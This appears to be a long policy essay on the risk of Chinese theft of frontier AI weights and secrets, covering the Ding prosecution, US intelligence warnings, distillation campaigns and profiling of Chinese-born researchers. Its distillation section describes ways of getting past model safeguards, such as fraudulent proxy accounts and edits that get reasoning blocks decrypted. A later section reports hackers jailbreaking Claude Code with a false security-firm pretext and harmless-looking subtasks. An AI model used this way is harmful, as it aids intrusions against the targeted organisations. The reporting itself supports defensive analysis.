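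Of everything in the Ding case, the human failures at Google apply most directly to weights. The intern who scanned Ding's badge and the investigator who accepted his signed statement both trusted a colleague. Labs rely on the same kind of judgement when they require two people to approve access to weights, and the rule offers little protection if the second person approves as a favour.

Stolen documents can also help someone steal weights later. RAND warns labs at SL3 to assume that an attacker may have studied a system for longer than its developers have, and files like Ding's would help an attacker begin that study. Prosecutors did not claim that anyone used Ding's documents this way, but a hostile intelligence service that obtained them would have learned something about the machines on which Google trains its models.

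The case cannot show whether defences built for weights would have held. The trial dealt with how Google monitored its documents. As far as anyone knows, Ding never tried to take a model, so he never tested defences such as traffic limits or a second approver. Concluding from his uploads that he could have taken Google's best model means assuming that Google guarded the model no better than its internal web pages.

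There is also no public record of a state stealing a frontier lab's closed weights (those the developer keeps private). This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* expected in 2024 that states had already stolen weights, but he offered no evidence of a particular theft.

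The fourth premise holds for documents and insights, because Ding's method would probably still work at any lab that lets many people read them on ordinary laptops. An employee acting alone would now find it much harder to steal weights from a lab that really meets SL3. The best evidence that a state could still steal them comes from the labs, which have mostly designed their defences for weaker attackers.

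## What US officials have warned, and on what evidence

US intelligence officials were warning about Chinese theft from AI companies before the public had heard of Linwei Ding. Many state attacks stay secret, but these officials see intercepted messages and agents' reports that outsiders don't, so they should know better than anyone whether such theft has happened. Legislators take their warnings seriously for this reason. But officials rarely publish their evidence, so outsiders have to judge the warnings by their exact wording, the examples given and what officials stand to gain from being believed.

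### The Five Eyes chiefs at Stanford

On 17 October 2023, the heads of the domestic security services of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University. Mike Burgess of Australia accused China of the "most sustained, scaled, and sophisticated theft of intellectual property" in history, according to a transcript from the Hoover Institution (2023), which hosted the event.

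AI was a small part of the discussion. When the moderator asked which technologies adversaries wanted, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, named AI along with quantum computing, biotechnology and robotics. He then talked mostly about the misuse of AI, such as writing code for cyberattacks or imitating a child's voice in a fake kidnapping. On theft, he said the Chinese were "keenly interested in stealing our AI" because America led the world in it. He supported this claim about what China wants with a motive but gave no example of a theft.

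One of the chiefs said it was "not enough to cry wolf" and gave the example of a Canadian business leader who was surprised to learn that investigators had traced parts to Russian drones. The transcript attributes this to Wray, but the speaker was evidently David Vigneault, then head of Canada's service. Stockhead's *Five Eyes go public over brazen China threat* reported that Burgess had revealed a foiled plot at a leading Australian research institute. That case is more relevant to securing frontier AI labs, although the target was not one.

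The chiefs also reported a "sharp rise" in attempts to steal intellectual property, according to The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023). They were describing hostile states in general. An intelligence service that looks harder will also find more attempts even if no more are being made.

Wray can't have had Ding in mind, because Google went to the FBI only in January 2024. His remark about AI must have come from secret information or from what China had stolen in other fields. This makes Ding's arrest a partly independent test of the warning. The case confirmed that someone with ties to Chinese companies would take AI documents, but it did not confirm Wray's warning about the Chinese government.

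### The FBI's numbers

In July 2022, at the London headquarters of the British security service MI5, Wray made his most quoted claim, that China's hacking programme was "bigger than that of every other major country combined", according to FCW's *FBI chief sounds off on China cyber threats* (2022). He said much the same at Stanford 15 months later. In January 2024 the chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP cited the FBI for a similar claim, that the programme was the world's largest. All three statements rest on one agency's estimate. At Stanford, Wray didn't say whether he was comparing staff, budgets or attacks.

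He told a House Appropriations hearing in April 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts by at least 50 to 1 even if all of them worked only on China, according to Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*. At the same hearing, he asked for another $63 million to hire 200 more people for cyber work, according to International Business Times' *FBI Director*.

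The ratio could be true despite the request, since an agency outnumbered 50 to 1 would also ask for money. But it compares a whole country's hackers with the staff of one American agency. It leaves out the military's Cyber Command, companies' own security teams, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The ratio is a reasonable argument for hiring at the FBI, but it provides little evidence about how often Chinese hackers get into AI labs.

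The FBI's best-known caseload figure, Wray's count of more than 2,000 investigations into theft by the Chinese government, is far higher than the 224 incidents on the CSIS list. The FBI can open an investigation on a suspicion, and some investigations end without finding a theft, so the difference between the two figures does not measure hidden espionage. Estimating the number of thefts from Wray's figure would require knowing what share of the investigations confirmed one.

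The figure also covers every kind of technology, and Wray gave it ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. There seems to be no public figure for how many FBI investigations involve AI companies.

### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

Prosecutors, unlike intelligence chiefs, eventually have to show their evidence. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a group of prosecutors, investigators and export control officials, to keep advanced technology away from hostile states. Its priorities included AI, supercomputing and quantum technology.

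The strike force announced its first five cases that May. One was against Weibao Wang, the engineer accused of taking the source code for Apple's car project, and others involved goods for Russia and Iran. The Justice Department later credited the strike force with coordinating the charges against Ding and against Chenguang Gong, who took missile-sensor designs.

The public therefore heard about Wang, Gong and Ding through a single programme set up to find such cases. This doesn't weaken the evidence against any of them. But three announcements in two years can't show that thefts were becoming more common, because the government had just started looking for them in a more organised way. Of the three men, only Ding took anything from a frontier lab.

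### The annual threat assessments

Every year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes an unclassified summary of the threats that US intelligence agencies consider most serious. These summaries are the closest thing to an agreed official view, and the agencies word them carefully.

In early 2024, US agencies wrote that China was trying to speed up its technological development through investment, intellectual property theft, cyber operations and the recruitment of experts, among other means. They listed AI as one of five Chinese priorities, according to the extracts in the University of South Florida's *US Threat Assessment* (2024). The agencies did not write that China steals from AI labs, though readers could easily infer it by combining these two statements.

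ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to Baird Maritime's *US intel chiefs say China poses biggest military, cyber threat*. The assessment also said that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies on three continents, and that as many as 80% of US economic espionage cases up to 2021 involved Chinese entities.

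The 80% figure comes from a count of legal cases, not an intelligence finding. For part of the period it covers, the Justice Department was telling prosecutors, through its China Initiative, to look for Chinese theft in particular. And if the agencies meant economic espionage in the legal sense, the figure leaves out theft for American competitors, because that crime requires a foreign government to benefit. The figure would then measure China's share of the cases in which prosecutors named a foreign government, not its share of all theft.

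AI became much more prominent in the 2026 edition. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called it a major subtheme. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) described China as the most capable competitor in AI and credited its progress to talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The passages on AI, cyber threats and China's strategy do not mention theft of AI technology. The assessment did warn about insiders who get around strong security, but the country it named was North Korea, whose IT workers use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies.

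The agencies used information up to 14 March 2026 but didn't cite a jury's conviction of Ding six weeks earlier, which was then the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

The agencies' silence is not strong evidence that China has left the labs alone. The assessment is short and mainly covers the most direct threats of the coming year. It also calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to private-sector networks, which would include those of AI companies. Politics may also have influenced the omission. Washington and Beijing had reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, a few months earlier, and the agencies noted that China wanted a stable economic relationship. But the assessment doesn't support the claim that US intelligence has publicly concluded that China is stealing frontier AI.

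### What changed inside government

In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, announced an AI Security Center. It followed an NSA study that had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). This is one of the earliest official statements about AI models in particular, though calling theft and sabotage a challenge does not necessarily mean that either had happened.

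The Record reported that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center was to help companies "understand the threats against their intellectual property". The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* describes the centre's work more broadly. In it, Nakasone defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", which covers tampering with a model as well as theft.

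President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, judged that foreign states were "almost certainly" trying to acquire American advances in AI and put them to their own use. Intelligence agencies normally use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95%. That confidence applies only to the claim that foreign states are trying, not to whether they have succeeded. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) reproduces the memorandum with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

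The memorandum gave ODNI and the National Security Council staff 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, the official ranking of what agencies should collect information about. The aim was to get better at spotting foreign spies who targeted American AI and chip companies. Administration officials described such spying as a "top-tier intelligence priority", according to The Record. ODNI also had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them.

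The memorandum called for the government to guard model weights and other "critical technical artifacts", meaning anything that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use. Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the term because it would also cover algorithms.

Both deadlines fell after Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the first by only two days. When the memorandum appeared, Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, had pointed out that anything due after that date would depend on the next administration. The public record doesn't show whether the agencies finished either task.

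The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), makes one recommendation on protecting AI companies, which is that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies should work with leading developers against "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The plan sets no deadline for this work. Its separate centre for sharing information about AI security threats is meant for critical infrastructure such as power and water, not for the labs in particular.

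The plan's strictest security requirement applies to data centres that run AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. They must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a standard close to RAND's definition of SL5. The administration evidently took such attacks seriously, but it asked for that level of protection only where the government's own secrets were at stake.

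In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House complained that the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the government depend on single vendors. Neither complaint concerned counterintelligence.

| | October 2024 memorandum | July 2025 Action Plan | June 2026 memorandum |
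|---|---|---|---|
| What agencies should collect intelligence on | Foreign spying on US AI and chip companies | Foreign frontier AI projects | Foreign AI technology, its uses and its governance |
| Help for AI developers | Timely information about hackers and spies | Joint work against hackers and insiders | Threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, support like that for defence contractors |
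| Infrastructure and supply chain | A list of weak points within 180 days | Keeping adversaries' technology out | Better physical and cyber security at data centres |
| Thefts from AI companies cited as examples | None | None | None |

Government help for AI developers continued under the new president and became more specific. The new memorandum gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, and it kept the NSA's AI Security Center and gave it a central part in them. The partnerships cover distillation as well as help with vetting staff. Of the additions, the vetting help is the most relevant to a case like Ding's, although a background check at hiring might well have found nothing, because Google hired him about three years before a Chinese start-up offered him a job.

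The new text omits the two tasks from 2024. It directs the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI, which is a different job from catching foreigners who spy on American AI. A classified annex may cover that spying, so the omission doesn't show that the government has stopped treating it as a priority. None of the three documents required companies to do anything.

### Officials as witnesses

It would be a mistake to dismiss these warnings just because officials keep their evidence secret, since publishing it could cost them a source.

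But secrecy has not stopped officials from naming victims outside AI. At the hearing in January 2024, the chair of the House committee listed the health insurer Anthem and the government's personnel office among the targets of Chinese hackers, and said that US agencies had found the hackers inside critical infrastructure. No official seems to have named a frontier lab in the same way. Officials may know less about AI companies, which have no general duty to report a theft of secrets to them. Either way, the argument that officials must know more than they have said is weaker for AI than for infrastructure.

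Officials also have reasons to play the threat up or down. Wray wanted money for staff. An administration has a reason to accuse China of theft when it is restricting chip exports, and to say less when it is negotiating a trade truce. The most useful statements are specific enough to check, and officials have made few of these about AI.

When the jury convicted Ding, an FBI official said that he had stolen on behalf of the Chinese government, but a judge later found too little evidence that he had even meant to benefit it. The official may have known something that prosecutors couldn't use in court. More likely, the FBI claimed more than its evidence supported, since nothing has come out since then to back up the claim. Officials had much stronger evidence in the case of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer convicted over aviation secrets, because they had his phones.

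Repetition makes the evidence about AI look larger than it is. The policy documents give no examples, and the officials and witnesses who do give one usually cite Ding. In 2026, his theft of one set of files led to a Justice Department announcement in January, testimony in both houses of Congress in April and State Department sanctions in October.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that China's government is stealing from AI labs, and that a case like Ding's is three times as likely to turn up if it is than if it isn't. Learning of the case should raise their confidence to 50%. If an official then issues a warning based on that case, and they treat the warning as new evidence of the same strength, they will reach 75% by counting the case twice. The 2023 warnings avoid this double counting because they came before the case, so they deserve more weight than the later ones that cite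 it, even though they were vaguer.

After the Stanford event, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations groundless and said that China was committed to protecting intellectual property. Chinese officials also regularly describe the United States as the world's biggest hacker. Burgess had conceded at Stanford that all nations spy, but argued that China's theft from companies went well beyond traditional espionage.

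A government would deny such theft whether or not it was guilty, so a denial reveals little. Beijing's denials are even weaker evidence because its foreign ministry dismissed the charges against Xu as a fabrication before a jury convicted him. But a false denial about jet engines doesn't prove a theft from an AI lab. No US official seems to have publicly accused China of taking a particular lab's model weights, so Beijing has had no specific allegation to deny.

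## Copying a model through its answers

US officials have been more specific about distillation, or training one model on another's answers, than about the theft of weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models on a huge scale.

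### How distillation works

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. To distil a competitor's model, a developer needs access to it. Anthropic does not sell its model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing developers' questions with those of unrelated customers.

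Those customers include professors, students and hobbyists, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that some proxies also sell records of their customers' questions and answers to Chinese model developers. A developer can therefore get training data without opening any accounts.

Next, the developer picks a skill, such as fixing faulty code, and sends the model tens of thousands of questions that require it. The most useful answers often include the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

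The developer then trains its own model on the answers, adjusting the weights to make the model more likely to produce the same words in reply to the same questions. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as rewards.

Training on a model's answers copies how it behaves on the kinds of question the developer asked it, but not its weights, training code or data centre design. It is also cruder than the original 2015 method, in which the student model learned the probability its teacher gave to every possible answer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that customers don't get enough information to do that.

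Lambert adds that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, so using them well is a research problem. Such answers also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and most of the computing power goes into generating these attempts.

Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, because the weights never leave the server. Lambert estimates that two of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At about 4.5 bytes a token, that is 0.7 to 1.8 terabytes of text, as much data as the weights of a large model. But limiting outgoing traffic does not help, because that traffic is the product the company sells.

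A lab has to defend the service instead. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains one defence. Claude's reasoning reaches software developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next message so that Claude can continue. A user could edit the earlier part of the conversation to get Claude to decrypt a block and print it. Anthropic now rejects such edits on its newest models, and on several others for accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

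The three agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. That would make the distillers' training data worse, but customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers too. Toner (2026), who testified at the same Senate hearing as Lyons, described a similar trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

### The accusations and the evidence

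*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create its model. According to CyberScoop, American companies told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts. An OpenAI executive wrote that DeepSeek employees had also got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning.

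A year later, Mahmood told the committee that the copying was so extensive that DeepSeek's V3 model, the basis for its R1 reasoning model, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because V3 could have learned the name from ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. Mahmood also estimated that DeepSeek's first distillation efforts had probably produced only a few thousand samples, which is hard to reconcile with copying on that scale.

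OpenAI made broader accusations in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026. It said DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using its models to filter training data and imitate human feedback, as well as to generate answers. It also reported distillation from Russia. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it attributed about four-fifths of those exchanges to MiniMax.

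| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Published basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, account data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
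| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Account data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. We would expect this of a developer trying to copy the best model available. Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

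Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The other two campaigns were large enough to matter. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, was trained on a dataset of 20 billion tokens in one stage. Still, he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities.

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might need. A distiller can therefore keep each account inconspicuous, so a company has to find connections between accounts to detect the campaign.

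On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. Johnson noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

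The agencies' September advisory went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. But its account of which models DeepSeek copied, and when, can't be right as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

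Better evidence that distillation matters came in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with a model of about three trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The claim comes from one anonymous person familiar with the matter, and new US limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad threatened to delay the model further. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, which it said performed as well as models three or four times the size.

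### Replies, and whether it is theft

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on OpenAI's memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson about Fable, and Z.AI did not reply to The Business Times about its delay. DeepSeek's researchers had answered the earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published their paper on R1. They said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had learned from web pages, which would have included AI-written text.

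China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to the article. Distillation is common, but the ministry's defence does not address the allegation of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

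Lambert says that American and Chinese developers routinely train models on another model's answers. He treats distilling a competitor's model as a breach of its terms of service, and uses the word "steal" only when describing other people's accusations. He writes that American academics used to worry about breaking these terms, but no company took action against the smaller developers. Johnson reports the further objection that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on other people's work, mostly without permission or payment.

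American trade secret law could support either side. An answer that a company sells to any customer is hard to call a secret, and the law permits reverse engineering. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, which could cover the use of false identities. Reasoning that a company encrypts is also easier to call a secret than an ordinary answer. No prosecution seems to have settled the question.

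### Using Claude to spy on others

Chinese hackers have also used an American model to spy on other organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm carrying out legitimate tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret.

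The victims of this campaign were the organisations the hackers broke into. Anthropic lost no weights or research, and the hackers were not trying to train a model. Anthropic published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check its attribution. If the attribution was right, the campaign was state-run espionage, whereas no court has found that Ding's case was.

### What the word "theft" hides

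Mahmood's testimony puts distillation, Ding's documents and the possible theft of weights under a single heading about China's methods for "stealing and subverting" American AI. His recommendations separate them better, with a task force for distillation and security standards for the labs. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) uses the language of theft for distillation alone. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April, also has "theft" in its title, although it concerns extracting a model's abilities through questions.

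Some news reports blurred the difference further. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains distillation accurately, but its headline would fit Ding's case equally well. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* gets it wrong in the text too, describing the Chinese companies as "cracking into" American networks when Kratsios had accused them of using proxy accounts and tricking models into revealing more than they should.

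The choice of word affects which remedy seems to follow. The House bill would have the government publish a list of distillers and let the president freeze their property, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. An October bill would have a federal standards agency write guidance, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. Neither the bills nor a blacklisting would make weights harder to steal.

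Distillation matters to the argument about weights mainly as evidence of motive. If the accusations are true, several large Chinese companies want American models' abilities enough to break rules on a large scale. That is stronger evidence of demand than Ding's start-up with three employees. It is weaker evidence of the state's motives, because the agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and a government can know about something without ordering it.

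Mahmood also argues that distillation would keep Chinese models a steady few months behind American ones. If he is right, that lag is no reason to suspect that anyone has stolen weights.

The Claude Code campaign is a more direct argument for guarding weights. Anthropic could detect the hackers and close their accounts because they were using Claude on servers the company could monitor. With a stolen copy, they could have continued unseen. But the campaign also shows that spies can get a lot of use out of a frontier model without stealing it.

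A company that can buy most of what it wants through a proxy has little reason to risk breaking into a lab. If safeguards like Anthropic's make a model's answers much less useful for training, companies that have relied on distillation could eventually be more tempted to steal the weights.

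## Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Labs that fear theft have to decide which employees to worry about. Ding is a Chinese national, and most of the engineers in the car cases also had ties to China. Some people conclude from these cases that Chinese-born researchers are a security risk, and treating them as one would affect a large part of the American AI workforce.

### The argument for suspicion

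MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. MacroPolo treats the first degree as a sign of origin, so the 38% includes people who have since become American citizens. It also covers both universities and companies. The only estimates for the labs themselves are impressions, such as Thiergart's guess that about 70% of xAI's technical staff were East Asian, a wider group than Chinese.

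China's intelligence services therefore have many people to approach, and they can pressure those with family in China. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* in 2025. In it, Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the National Security Council, describes Chinese police calling in parents and relatives to make students abroad hand over information. The article also says a Chinese state scholarship body, which funds an estimated 15% of Chinese students at American universities, requires regular reports on their research.

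Counts of known spies also seem to support the suspicion. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil for governments or companies between 1990 and 2019. He puts the annual chance of a China-born person committing espionage at about 1 in 404,000. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the study, puts the chance for native-born Americans at 1 in 13.1 million. By these figures, a China-born resident was about 32 times as likely to be a known spy as a native-born American.

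The Stanford Review's evidence is stronger on coercion than on theft. The Review interviewed more than a dozen people, most of them anonymously, but did not identify any stolen AI technology. Its most detailed story is about "Charles Chen", who posed online as a Stanford student and approached real students, nearly all of them women researching China. Experts told the Review that he was probably an agent of the Ministry of State Security. He had no connection with Stanford, so vetting Stanford's Chinese students would not have exposed him.

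The article's only named example of a spy at Stanford is Chen Song, a visiting neurologist whom prosecutors accused of hiding her military ties on a visa application. It doesn't mention that prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021 and a judge dismissed it the same day, according to APA Justice, a civil rights group. Prosecutors dropped four similar cases that week, including one against a visiting AI researcher at UCLA, according to The Scientist's *US Moves to Drop Visa Fraud Charges Against Chinese Researchers*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. prosecutors move to drop cases against Chinese researchers* (2021) reported that defence lawyers had just obtained memos in which FBI analysts questioned the value of such prosecutions.

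Turpin and two colleagues at the Hoover Institution later wrote to the Stanford Review. Their letter, *How Universities Should Respond to Chinese Government Interference*, called the threat serious but warned that applying the word "espionage" too broadly "risks flawed prosecutions". Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) distinguished the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese students and staff on campus. The Review had also written that ethnicity should not be a basis for investigation.

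### Why a higher rate still identifies almost nobody

A risk that is 32 times higher can still be very small. At Nowrasteh's rate, 10,000 China-born people would produce one known spy about every 40 years. That rate is too low for lab employees because it is based on the general population, which includes children, pensioners and millions of people with no access to secrets. It also leaves out uncaught spies.

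A rough calculation for the labs can allow for both problems. Suppose that 10,000 Chinese-born people (an invented figure) work at frontier labs and have access to valuable secrets. As with the estimates from Ding's single prosecution, the estimated number of thieves among them depends on how likely a theft is to lead to charges.

| Chance that a theft leads to charges | Estimated thieves among 10,000 | Innocent employees for each thief |
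|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4,999 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 499 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 |

Even if investigators miss 99 of every 100 thefts, a manager who suspects an employee only because they were born in China will be wrong 99% of the time.

Better tests have the same problem. In the middle row, a vetting interview that flagged 90% of thieves and only 5% of innocent people would flag 18 thieves and 499 innocent employees, so about one flagged person in 29 would be a thief. That might justify a closer look at someone's file access, but not dismissing them.

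Screening by birthplace would also miss many spies. Nowrasteh found 276 people who had spied for China and 184 spies of any kind who came from China, so at least a third of China's spies were born elsewhere. Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI's office, is a Saudi national.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried to find spies by looking at people's links to China. In November 2018 it launched the China Initiative to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Some of the cases involved real thefts, including one in which the chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty. But prosecutors also charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. They argued that even when nobody had stolen anything, the concealment was part of a Chinese government effort to exploit American research.

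Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian expert in nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to stand trial. The FBI began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and secret membership of a talent plan. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) reports that both suspicions proved unfounded, but that agents kept investigating and turned to his NASA research grants. Congress bars NASA from paying for collaboration with China, and Hu had not told his university about a part-time post in Beijing. *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (Times Higher Education, 2021) reports that the FBI admitted at trial to watching him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States.

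The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on all counts. Varlan found no evidence that Hu had meant to deceive NASA. Hu had told his NASA contacts about his work with Chinese institutions, and some official documents suggested that the funding ban didn't apply to university staff. The university had fired Hu before the acquittal because he was Canadian and could not renew his permission to work while under indictment.

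In January 2021, agents arrested Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, for allegedly hiding Chinese affiliations in a 2017 application to the Energy Department. A year later, a department official told prosecutors that Chen had not been required to disclose any of them, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. Chen's lawyers at Nixon Peabody (2022) report that prosecutors then conceded they could not "meet [their] burden of proof at trial". A judge dismissed the case.

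The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, partly over concerns about racial and ethnic bias. Feng (2024) reported for NPR that the programme had brought more than 70 cases, about 90% of them involving people of Chinese ethnicity. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, usually on much lesser charges. MIT Technology Review's database of the cases showed a similar pattern. Courts had not necessarily cleared the other defendants, since charges against people abroad can stay open for years.

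Hu's and Chen's cases show what can happen when investigators start from a person's ties to China. Hu's investigators had no theft to explain, and when their espionage theory failed they looked for another offence. The two cases are poor evidence about theft from companies, because neither man was charged with stealing anything.

### Whether prosecutors treat Chinese defendants differently

Two studies published in September 2021 looked at prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law behind both sets of charges against Ding. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examined 276 defendants charged between 1996 and 2020. The Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, co-produced the study.

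| | Western names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared, or convicted only of a minor offence such as a false statement | 11% | 25% |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 27 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 51% | 83% |

Kim fairly describes the people in the top row as possibly innocent, but calling them falsely accused goes too far, because prosecutors also drop cases for reasons other than innocence, such as losing key evidence. Kim had to guess ethnicity from names. Kim also could not compare how serious the crimes were, so the longer sentences may partly reflect more valuable secrets. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an earlier version of the research, accepted that different rates of offending might explain some of the difference in charges.

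Kim also found that 46% of all defendants had allegedly stolen for someone in China and 42% for an American person or business. The 46% figure is compatible with the Justice Department's claim that 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved a benefit to China, because Kim also counted ordinary trade secret theft, which the department's figure leaves out. Guo (2021), in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*, wrongly wrote that Kim's finding contradicted the department's claim.

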